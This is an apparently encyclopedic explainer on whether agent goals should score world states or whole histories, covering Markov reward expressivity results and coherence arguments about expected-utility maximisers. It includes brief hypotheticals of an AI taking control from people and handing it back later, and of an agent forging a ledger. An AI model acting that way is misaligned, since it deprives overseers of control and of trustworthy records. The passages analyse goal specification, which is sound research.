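# Agent goals defined over whole histories instead of world states

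## States, histories and what a goal is a function of

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A designer can express the goal mathematically as a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The designer must choose whether an outcome is a state of the world at one moment, such as the temperature of a room, or a history. A history, also called a trajectory, is the whole sequence of actions and observations, or of actions and states, from the start of an interaction up to some time or without end. A heating system's goal could be about a state, such as the room being at 20 degrees, or about a history, such as the room never falling below 18 degrees overnight. A thermometer reading at dawn is not enough to establish that the system met the second goal.

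### The standard model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent improves by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes its textbook model. At each time step, the agent receives a state and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions by a policy, a rule for what to do in each state or, more generally, after each history. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with a discount factor that shrinks the later ones. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

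A Markov decision process (MDP) is this loop plus the Markov property, the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat the property as a requirement of the state rather than of the world. A state has it if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. In one of their examples, a robot that collects empty cans has only two states, battery high and battery low. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and -3 whenever its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. Two states are enough because how the battery got low doesn't affect what happens next.

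The reward in an MDP is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Which goals this covers depends on what the designer has put into the state.

### The mail robot

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 by 5 grid. The mail room is in the top-left corner, the office in the bottom-right corner and the server room in the middle. The robot can move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It must fetch the mail, then deliver it to the office, and never enter the server room. Its state is only its position, so there are 25 states. The robot's movement has the Markov property because its next square depends only on its current square and its move. But whether it has completed the task depends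 on which squares it has visited and in what order.

A reward based only on position is the same whether or not the robot is carrying mail when it enters the office. Adding a reward for visiting the mail room doesn't fix this. The robot can make two round trips from its starting corner. Trip M goes four squares north to the mail room and back, and trip F goes four squares east to the office and back. If the robot makes trip M first, it delivers the mail, but if it makes trip F first, it reaches the office empty-handed and ends with the mail in the starting corner. Both orders contain the same moves between the same squares, equally often, so every reward based on positions and moves gives them the same total.

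Discounting breaks the tie but doesn't make the delivery the highest-scoring option. Let m and f be the discounted returns of the two trips, each measured from its own start, and let g, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which an eight-step delay multiplies a reward. The delivery scores m + gf and the empty-handed run scores f + gm, so the delivery scores higher only if m is larger than f. But then making trip M twice scores m + gm, which is higher than the delivery, so the robot would do better to visit the mail room again than to go to the office.

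A designer can still get the robot to deliver mail with a reward based on position, by rewarding each step of one fixed route that passes through the mail room first. But this reward specifies the route rather than the delivery. If somebody picked up the robot and set it down beyond the mail room, it would collect the remaining reward without carrying any mail. Sutton and Barto advise against such rewards because a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

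The server room poses a different problem. A penalty on the middle square discourages the robot from entering, but enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Once the robot has left the room, its position does not show that it was ever there.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. This reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on earlier parts of the history as well as on the present. The robot's state, however, records only current requests and deliveries. Depending on how often people ask and how much effort coffee takes to make, the robot may learn to make it always or never, regardless of what the user requested.

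### Four things a goal can score

"State" and "history" each cover two cases, and the differences among the four matter for almost everything that follows.

| What the goal scores | A goal of this kind for the mail robot |
|---|---|
| The final state | Be in the office at the end |
| Each state as it occurs, with the scores added up | Spend as few steps as possible in the server room |
| The observation history | See the mail room, later the office, and never the server room |
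| The action-observation history | The same, and never push against the glass wall of the mail room |

The goals in the first two rows are state-based. Strictly, the sum in the second row is also a function of the whole history, but a very restricted one. Leaving discounting aside, twenty-five numbers define the sum for the mail robot, and what one step contributes never depends on any other step.

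An observation history records only what the agent observed, and an action-observation history also records what it did. Suppose the mail room has a glass north wall and a brick west wall. A robot that pushes against either wall stays put and observes the same square as before, so only a record of its actions shows which wall it pushed. The table uses observations because an agent often does not see the full state, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and may then need memory just to act well. The mail robot observes its position, so its observation is the same as the state.

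Much of the theory starts from histories rather than states. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works in the framework of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, where a utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations. Some of the agents Hibbard discusses use only the observations. A goal-seeking agent, for instance, scores 1 when its observations show that the goal has been reached. Hibbard's own proposal also uses the actions, because the agent scores a model of the environment that it has learned from both what it did and what it saw. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, likewise define reward as a function of the history so far, the latest action and the latest observation. Their reward function expresses the agent's preferences over what it has done and observed, whereas in Sutton and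 Barto's loop the environment supplies the reward as a separate signal. In Lu and colleagues' account, a score may still be one of the observations.

### Putting the history into the state

An easy and logically correct reply to the mail robot's troubles is that the designer chose a poor state. If the state is the entire history so far, each new state is the previous one with the latest action and observation attached, so the Markov property holds automatically and any reward on histories becomes a reward on states. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, grant that a rich enough state space can encode such rewards, and Gaon and Brafman say that adding information to the state always works except in pathological cases.

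The number of histories also grows quickly with the length of the episode. With 4 actions and 20 steps there are 4²⁰ action sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need almost 13 days to try each one once. At 30 steps it would need about 36,500 years. These figures are for a robot whose moves always succeed; if it sometimes slips, each action sequence can lead to many histories. There are even more yes-or-no facts about histories, because each fact picks out a set of histories, and n histories have 2ⁿ subsets. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) therefore describes the number of possible facts as growing double-exponentially with the length of the episode. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite the explosion with length as one reason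 for concentrating on Markov rewards, since it is unclear whether general rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning.

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out a problem besides size, which is that no history ever repeats. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state s satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that V(s) is the largest expected value of r + γV(s′) over the available actions, where r is the next reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The same states appear on both sides, and an agent that keeps returning to s can average what happened on each visit. The same equation can be written with histories in place of states, but the history on the right-hand side is always longer than the one on the left, so the agent never returns to the same history. Hutter concludes that this rules out any learning method that works by counting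 visits.

Geometrically, the map of 25 squares, where many paths meet, has become a tree whose branches never rejoin. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) draws this contrast for systems in current use. A robot arm can reach the same joint configuration by many motions, so its histories merge. A language model's state is the text so far, and each new token (a word or piece of a word) extends it, so two different token sequences never lead to the same state. For such a system, a reward on the final state is already a reward on the whole history of tokens. The model can still learn because a neural network treats similar texts similarly, and in effect it has to learn which differences between histories to ignore.

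Lu and colleagues observe that an agent that consults its full history to assess rewards or choose actions needs memory and computation that grow without bound, even if it compresses the record. They propose a bounded summary that the agent updates at each step, and warn that this restriction can reduce performance. Calling the history a state therefore settles very little in practice, because a designer still needs to know which summary of the history is enough.

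### Which summary is enough

The mail robot needs to remember very little of its history. Besides its position, it can store one of four notes: no mail yet, carrying mail, delivered, or entered the server room. This gives at most 25 × 4 = 100 states instead of a trillion, and a reward for moving from "carrying mail" to "delivered" is an ordinary Markov reward on these states.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives two conditions for a summary to be sufficient when the agent sees only part of the state. The summary and the next action must together determine the expected reward. The summary must also determine the probabilities of the next summary, so that the agent can update it without going back to the full record. Position plus note meets both conditions. Lu and colleagues use a window of recent observations in their simplified version of DQN, a program that learned to play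 arcade games from the last few screen images. Such a window would not be sufficient here. The office is at least eight moves from the mail room, so a robot that remembered only its last four squares would always have forgotten the mail room by the time it reached the office. A longer window can also fail, because the robot may take a detour that exceeds it.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the conditions under which an enlarged model can replace the original. Each enlarged state must correspond to one original state, with the same actions and transition probabilities, and the two models must give the same rewards along every feasible sequence of states. An optimal policy for the enlarged model then translates into a history-dependent policy that is optimal for the original. The paper's smallest example has two states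 and gives a reward only the first time a fact becomes true. Adding one bit that records whether the fact has been true before produces an ordinary MDP with four states.

Summaries like this are common. Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives the example of chess against an unchanging opponent, where the current position is enough. (The board alone is not quite enough, since the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved.) Hutter's 2014 paper adds classical physics, where roughly the last two observations are enough, and repeated independent draws, where counts of the outcomes are enough. It also proves that an agent doesn't strictly need the Markov property. A small MDP can still approximately solve the original problem, provided that the solution depends, at least approximately, only on the summary.

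Whether a summary is enough depends on the goal. Suppose the robot serves two offices and must bring them equal numbers of deliveries over an open-ended run. It has to track the difference between the two counts, which has no upper limit, so no finite set of notes can record it. If the designer instead requires that the difference never exceed three, eight notes are enough, one for each difference from −3 to 3 and one for failure.

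Bacchus and colleagues stress that finding the right notes by hand is often hard. Their algorithm builds the enlarged MDP automatically from formulas in a temporal logic. Gaon and Brafman's agent learns the notes from experience, as the states of a small automaton.

### Why a designer would want such goals

Everyday instructions often depend on history. Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a care robot that earns rewards for visiting the rooms of a ward in a given order, answering each patient's request within a set time, and making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The first reward depends on the order of events, and the second, like a promise, depends on what somebody asked for earlier. The third includes a prohibition, because a second dose within the eight hours breaks the rule however well the patient looks at the end. Gaon and Brafman give an example with a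 condition that can lapse, in which a robot should serve food only if the diner has washed their hands and done nothing since to dirty them. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, say that such tasks are arguably the norm in practice and Markovian ones the exception.

Fairness over time also depends on the history, because we can judge whether deliveries are fair to the second office only from the record of deliveries, not from a single one.

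Abel and colleagues count how an agent gets its result as part of the task. Their example is reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a lesser goal in under twenty. This seems to conflict with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the agent should achieve and not how it does so, but that advice concerns a designer's hunches about method, and sometimes the method is part of what the designer wants. Byrnes gives a higher-stakes example in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay on AI systems that let people switch them off. "The humans will remain in control" is a condition on everything that happens along the way, whereas "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" is a condition only on the final state. An AI could satisfy the second by taking control away from people now and handing it back much later.

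## What rewards on states cannot express

The mail robot's trouble may come from one badly chosen state or from a general limit of rewards on states. The difference matters because much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004 but did not specify what a goal is or how much of the past the reward may depend on. Testing the hypothesis requires settling both points first.

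### Three forms of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who gives a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing the reward he maximises. She can choose any Markov reward but cannot change the states, actions or transition probabilities. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is suboptimal. It can also be an ordering of policies, which lets her rank bad behaviour as well as good. For example, she can rank a robot that walks into a fire below one that never leaves its starting square, though neither reaches the goal. Or it can be an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which lets her express preferences about how Bob reaches the goal. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

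Their smallest example has two states and two actions. To illustrate it, suppose the mail robot travels back and forth between two offices and leaves one of two magazines, A or B, at each stop. Its state is the office it is in. A deterministic policy picks one magazine for each office, so there are four policies: AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the magazine for the first office.

Write p(A) for the total discounted reward that the robot collects at the first office if it always leaves A there, q(A) for the corresponding total at the second office, and p(B) and q(B) likewise. Because the reward is Markov, what the robot earns at one office doesn't depend on what it left at the other. The values of the four policies are therefore simple sums:

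V(AA) = p(A) + q(A)
V(AB) = p(A) + q(B)
V(BA) = p(B) + q(A)
V(BB) = p(B) + q(B)

It follows that V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA). Suppose Alice accepts any policy that leaves magazine A in at least one office. She wants AA, AB and BA to be optimal, but not BB. If the first three are all optimal, they have the same value v. The equation then gives V(BB) = v, so BB is optimal too.

Alice can still express this task if she doesn't need the three acceptable policies to score equally. A reward of 1 for each copy of A puts all three above BB, although AA scores higher than the other two. But no reward on states works if she wants the offices to receive different magazines so that they can swap. AB and BA would both have to score higher than AA and BB, and then the two sides of the equation could not be equal. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities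 doesn't help. Alice can solve the problem with one bit of history, by having the robot remember which magazine it left at its last stop and rewarding it for leaving the other one.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general rule for which sets of policies can be optimal. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state separately, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to those lists, including policies that choose among permitted actions at random. If A and B are both permitted at both offices, the set must contain all four magazine policies. Similarly, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would also be optimal.

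The rule also means that a Markov reward can single out any one deterministic policy by giving 0 for that policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. Alice could reward AB this way and get an acceptable robot, but BA, which she likes just as much, would then score lowest of the four. Skalse and Abate argue that such misrankings matter because agents in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies they do find.

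### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues give a procedure for all three forms of task that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For policies, the procedure first computes how often each one takes each action in each state, with later visits weighted less according to the discount factor. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The procedure then uses linear programming to search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is positive, the rewards express Alice's task, and if not, no Markov reward can.

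It is enough to compare a set of acceptable policies with the policies outside the set that differ from a member in a single state. An agent can make any policy optimal by improving it one state at a time, and if it starts outside the set, it must reach one of these policies just before it enters.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes Alice's list of policies, which can be very long. The mail robot with 25 squares and 4 moves has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If Alice may use only a finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. She also needs to know the transition probabilities. If Bob might face any of several environments, each may have a suitable reward even though no single reward suits them all.

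### Five axioms

A set of acceptable policies describes behaviour but not its purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from preferences over finite action-observation histories. Because chance often affects which history occurs, the preferences extend to lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories.

Four of the five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the designer prefers. Continuity means that if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as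 good as Y.

Together these four guarantee a utility function u on histories such that the better of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility. They already make the reward hypothesis true in a weak sense, because the designer can define each step's reward as the change it makes in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility. In general, though, such a reward depends on the entire history.

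The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward Markov. Under this axiom, putting the same step t (one observation and one action) in front of any two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. When the factor is 1, a designer who faces a coin toss between two histories doesn't mind which of them the extra step delays.

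Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, both functions of a single step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, and the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history t alone. By the fifth axiom, the difference in utility between t·h and t is γ(t) times the difference between h and the empty history, which gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, r(t) cancels out of the difference in utility between any two histories that begin with t, so the fifth axiom holds. The discount factor γ(t) may vary from step to step, a generalisation that Silviu Pitis defended in 2019. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

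Under the formula, a first step can weaken or erase the preference between two continuations, but never reverse it. Reasonable preferences often reverse. Suppose a patient needs exactly one pill, and the observations don't show whether the patient has had it. Taking a pill (t) is better than waiting (w), so u(t) > u(w). A second pill is dangerous, so u(t·w) should be greater than u(t·t). But by the formula, u(t·w) − u(t·t) = γ(t)[u(w) − u(t)], which cannot be positive. The magazine task violates the axiom in the same way, since A is the better choice after B and the worse one after A.

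The remedy is again to enlarge the state, this time by adding one bit that records whether the patient has taken the pill. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's observations contain more than the agent's.

Extra memory doesn't help with goals that break one of the first four axioms, because no utility function on histories represents them. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can break an axiom when it limits an expected total. Suppose the mail robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the probability of entering the server room at or below 10%. Under plan X, it makes one delivery with no risk of entering. Under plan Y, it makes three deliveries with a 20% risk, which exceeds the limit, so X is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at its charging point. The risk with Y falls to 10%, which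 the limit allows, and the expected number of deliveries is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for X. Y is now better, and the independence axiom rules out this reversal.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that arise in practice and work out, for each, when a Markov reward can reproduce the designer's full ranking of policies.

In a multi-objective task, each objective has its own reward, and the designer needs a rule for combining the expected totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a robot takes each delivery to one of two offices, and the designer wants the office that gets fewer deliveries to get as many as possible. Equal weights give every division of the deliveries the same score, and unequal weights give the highest score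 to serving only the favoured office, so no choice of weights makes an even split the single best option.

A utility function on histories can express fairness between the offices within each history, but not fairness between their expected deliveries, so whether it helps depends on what the designer means by worse-served. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin on the first day and from then on serves only the winning office. Both offices have the same expected number of deliveries, so the robot scores perfectly if the designer compares expectations. It gets the lowest possible score if the designer compares deliveries within each history, because one office always receives nothing.

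In risk-sensitive tasks, the designer cares about more than the average total reward. For example, a designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, which gives the reliable policy a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble an average of about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So no Markov reward has a total equal to the square root of another's, or to any other curved, increasing function of it.

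Taking the square root of each payment works only when there is a single payment. When payments accumulate, the worth of the next one depends on the total so far, which the state does not record. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose 0 or 1 for itself. With a heavy enough penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received so that the total is always 1, which requires it to remember the first payment.

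Skalse and Abate's result on risk covers every conceivable trajectory, including those impossible in a particular environment. A tree-shaped environment is an exception, because a reward on its final states can apply any function to the total. But the designer would need to know the tree in detail, and the reward would not carry over to another environment.

Modal tasks depend on what could happen as well as on what does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring an agent to always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it actually returns. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising each state from which the agent cannot return. But no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment, except in the trivial case where the possibilities don't affect the ranking of policies. The designer would have to find these states in advance, whereas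 a reinforcement learning agent is supposed to cope with environments that nobody has mapped.

Defining rewards over histories instead of states doesn't solve this problem. A robot can visit the same squares in the same order in two buildings, yet be able to return in only one of them because a door in the other locked behind it. Byrnes's condition that humans remain in control is arguably modal too, since control depends partly on what people could do if they chose.

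### How the alternatives compare

If Markov rewards are too weak, a designer needs to know what to use instead. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing down an objective. It counts one method as at least as expressive as a second if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ordering of policies that the second can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

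Two of the 17 are reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL). A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks the history and gives rewards based on it. In LTL, a designer writes a statement about an infinite history and scores a policy by the probability that the statement comes true. Both can express the magazine task. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 whenever the magazine differs from the last one, and an LTL formula can state that B always follows A and A always follows B.

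Reward machines and LTL formulas can each express orderings that the other cannot. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the designer wants "always A" to beat "always B" and "always B" to beat "always C". Rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C produce this ordering, so a reward machine can too. An LTL formula is either true or false of a history, and each of the three policies produces exactly one history. Each policy therefore scores 0 or 1, so at least two of them must tie.

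Conversely, LTL can express a goal that a reward machine with discounting cannot. Suppose a robot leaves a room with probability α at each step. The statement "the robot eventually leaves" has probability 1 for every positive α and probability 0 when α is 0, so LTL ranks all the positive values equally and above zero. Subramani and colleagues prove that a reward machine with discounting cannot reproduce this ranking, because a tiny change in the policy changes the policy's value only slightly. If every positive α has the same value, α = 0 must have that value as well.

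| Task | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL | Any utility function on histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave different magazines at the two offices | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank "always A" above "always B" above "always C" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually leave, however unlikely at each step | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Take the northern route at least half the time, with no preference beyond that | No | No | No | No |

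No utility function can express the goal in the last row, even one defined on whole histories. If such a function assigns more utility to the northern route, its expected value keeps rising as that route becomes more likely, and cannot level off at a probability of one half.

Subramani and colleagues also found that arbitrary functions of a Markov reward's total are as expressive as arbitrary functions of histories. With suitable rewards, every history has a different total, so the total identifies the history. This result is mainly of theoretical interest, because recovering the history from the total takes unlimited numerical precision. They suspect that the most expressive of the 17 formalisms are all intractable to optimise in general.

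Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. The results about what a formalism cannot express also hold for policies with memory, but some of the results about what a formalism can express do not.

### Whether the inexpressible tasks are contrived

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that nobody wants the tasks in these counterexamples. Abel and colleagues tested how rare such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward that could express them. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is good evidence that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks. It is weaker evidence about the tasks people care about, because the random sets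 weren't chosen to serve a purpose, and the policies a real designer would accept may well resemble one another.

The charge does fit another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so neither a reward function nor a utility function on histories can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption.

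Goals that break independence or continuity are harder to judge. Subramani and colleagues note that when only finitely many histories are possible, a designer who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms never needs more than a utility function on histories, and they question how much more general goals would add. The server-room example somewhat supports this doubt, because the coin toss lets the robot run a 20% risk that the designer would have refused outright. A designer who dislikes that result can assign a penalty to entering the room instead of limiting the probability of entering it. However, Skalse and Abate cite working algorithms for constrained and multi-objective problems, which suggests that engineers find such goals useful.

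Preferences that break only the fifth axiom don't raise the same doubt, since wanting a patient to take one pill and not two isn't irrational. These preferences also cause trouble when the reward is learned from human judgements rather than written by hand. Skalse and Abate observe, as do Subramani and colleagues, that methods for learning rewards this way usually fit a function of a single step. If people's judgement of the second pill depends on the first, and the state doesn't record the first, such a function can't fit their judgements, however much data there is.

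## Whether a utility function over histories rules out any behaviour

Utility functions on histories can express the magazine swap and many other goals that Markov rewards cannot, but this flexibility makes it harder to predict what an agent will do. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function on histories, we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it maximises one. This matters for the well-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous because rational agents maximise expected utility.

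### The argument from coherence

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent wastes something it values if it doesn't maximise expected utility. A 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Byrnes discusses in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap it back. After a hundred swaps, the customer is a dollar poorer and has the same kind of pizza as at the start. This strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the pineapple pizza) never does worse and sometimes does better.

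Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes how people get from such examples to a warning about AI:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy.
2. If people could spot this waste in an agent much smarter than themselves, the agent could spot it too, and would stop if stopping were worth the trouble.
3. Such an agent will therefore look to people like an expected utility maximiser.
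4. Expected utility maximisers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.
5. Highly capable AI is therefore dangerous unless its designers get its utility function exactly right.

Shah grants the first three steps but argues that they establish too little to support the fourth.

### A utility function for every policy

For any policy, however odd, Shah defines U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, and adds up these values over all time steps. The policy earns 1 at every step however the environment responds, and an agent that ever acts differently earns less. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, even in an unpredictable environment. If the mail robot shuffles back and forth for 20 steps, it scores 20 on the U defined from its policy, and a robot that delivers the mail scores less.

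The sum needs adjusting if the agent can end the episode early. Suppose the policy is to switch off at step 3, which gives a total of 3. An agent could get 19 by disobeying at step 3 and then following the policy through step 20. To fix this, the utility function can assign 1 to a history if every action in it matches the policy, and 0 otherwise.

The construction works only if U depends on the agent's actions. A utility function defined only on observation histories could not reward the mail robot for pushing against the glass wall but not the brick one. Policies that choose at random are also a partial exception, because they can be optimal only when they tie with the deterministic policies they mix, as is the case under Markov rewards.

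Shah explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour here because most of its axioms concern choices between lotteries, whereas somebody watching an agent in a world without chance sees it pick one history over others. The observer can always rank the chosen history highest. The theorem is still useful to an agent that already has probabilities and a complete set of preferences and needs to know how to act on them.

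Byrnes points out that the restaurant example works only if the customer's preferences are about which pizza to eat. A customer who doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen gets what they want for a cent per trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more ordinary case. Somebody who pays to travel to Paris and then pays again to travel home hasn't wasted the money, because they wanted to visit Paris.

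Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a fixed table of randomly generated actions. Each maximises a utility function, and nobody can exploit any of them, yet none seems to pursue a goal. Shah answers the objection that such agents aren't intelligent by arguing that an agent could in principle predict the world very accurately and never use its predictions to choose an action. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about people, not a consequence of coherence.

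The same examples undermine the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. That error leads to a minor injury, not a disaster. Shah thinks the worry applies to agents with goals, and that the argument needs a separate reason to expect such agents.

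### Goals about the final state

Coherence is more restrictive when outcomes are world states instead of histories. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove this for a simple model in which the current state and action determine the next state. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell exclude that case.

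Suppose the mail robot has waiting as a fifth action, and ten time steps, which is enough to get from any square to any other. Let v(s) be the value of ending on square s. If always waiting is optimal from every starting square, then v(mail room) ≥ v(office), because a robot that starts in the mail room stays there when it could have reached the office. The same argument starting from the office gives v(office) ≥ v(mail room), so the two values are equal. This reasoning applies to every pair of squares, so always waiting is optimal only if all 25 squares have the same value. A utility function on histories, by contrast, can give 1 to every history in which the robot never moves.

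In the general proof, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the final states to compute the best final value reachable from each earlier state. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest such value. Suppose two states each lead to either A or B, and the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B have the same best value, so the final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must be equally good. The theorem excludes exactly the policies for which a chain of such equalities links all the final states, because such a policy can be optimal only if all final states have the same value.

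The result depends on the agent receiving no rewards along the way. If rewards at earlier steps can be chosen freely, any policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields, where a suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but far fewer fields are possible in the empty space away from the charges. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does when nothing it values is directly at stake and it is working towards something later. They expect this to hold more widely, although their proof fails if the agent sees only part of the state.

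The theorem also rules out behaviour only if different paths can lead to the same state. In a comment on the post, Byrnes notes that it rules nothing out if the agent always starts in the same place and the possible paths form a tree, because only one path then leads to each final state. Another commenter gives the example of a building with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms. If only the final room counts, a policy that chooses room A after the front door and room B after the side door can be optimal only if the rooms are equally good. But if the state also records which door the agent used, there are four final states instead of two, and this policy can be strictly better than any other.

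If the state includes the history, the theorem therefore also rules out no behaviour. This is the case for a language model whose goal concerns only the text it produces, since its state is the text so far. In any environment, an observer also learns little from a single run. The square where the mail robot ends up could always be the one with the highest value, so the observer has to see what the robot does from several starting points.

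Goals over histories differ in practice from goals over states, even though the present contains traces of the past. In principle, physics might allow somebody to rewrite the preference "never use my little finger" as an immensely complicated preference about air molecules on 1 January 2050, but Byrnes considers this a technicality, since nobody could measure or compute such a thing. More practical records, such as a ledger, don't make the two kinds of goal equivalent either, because an agent that cared only about the ledger's contents in 2050 could do as it liked for 25 years and then forge them.

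### Pressure instead of proof

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still help predict behaviour, because it can make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can explain its behaviour as coherent. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a car that isn't moving. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both couples are behaving the same way for now, but the quarrelling couple will probably agree eventually and drive off.

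She also gives an example closer to AI, in which an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices, such as one that rewards agreeing to offers. But if the program internally prefers a better membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change if it can notice the conflict. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful programs may outcompete it.

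Grace expects such changes to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of trades. It would then waste less and get more of what it values, so pressure towards coherence would also tend to make agents more goal-directed.

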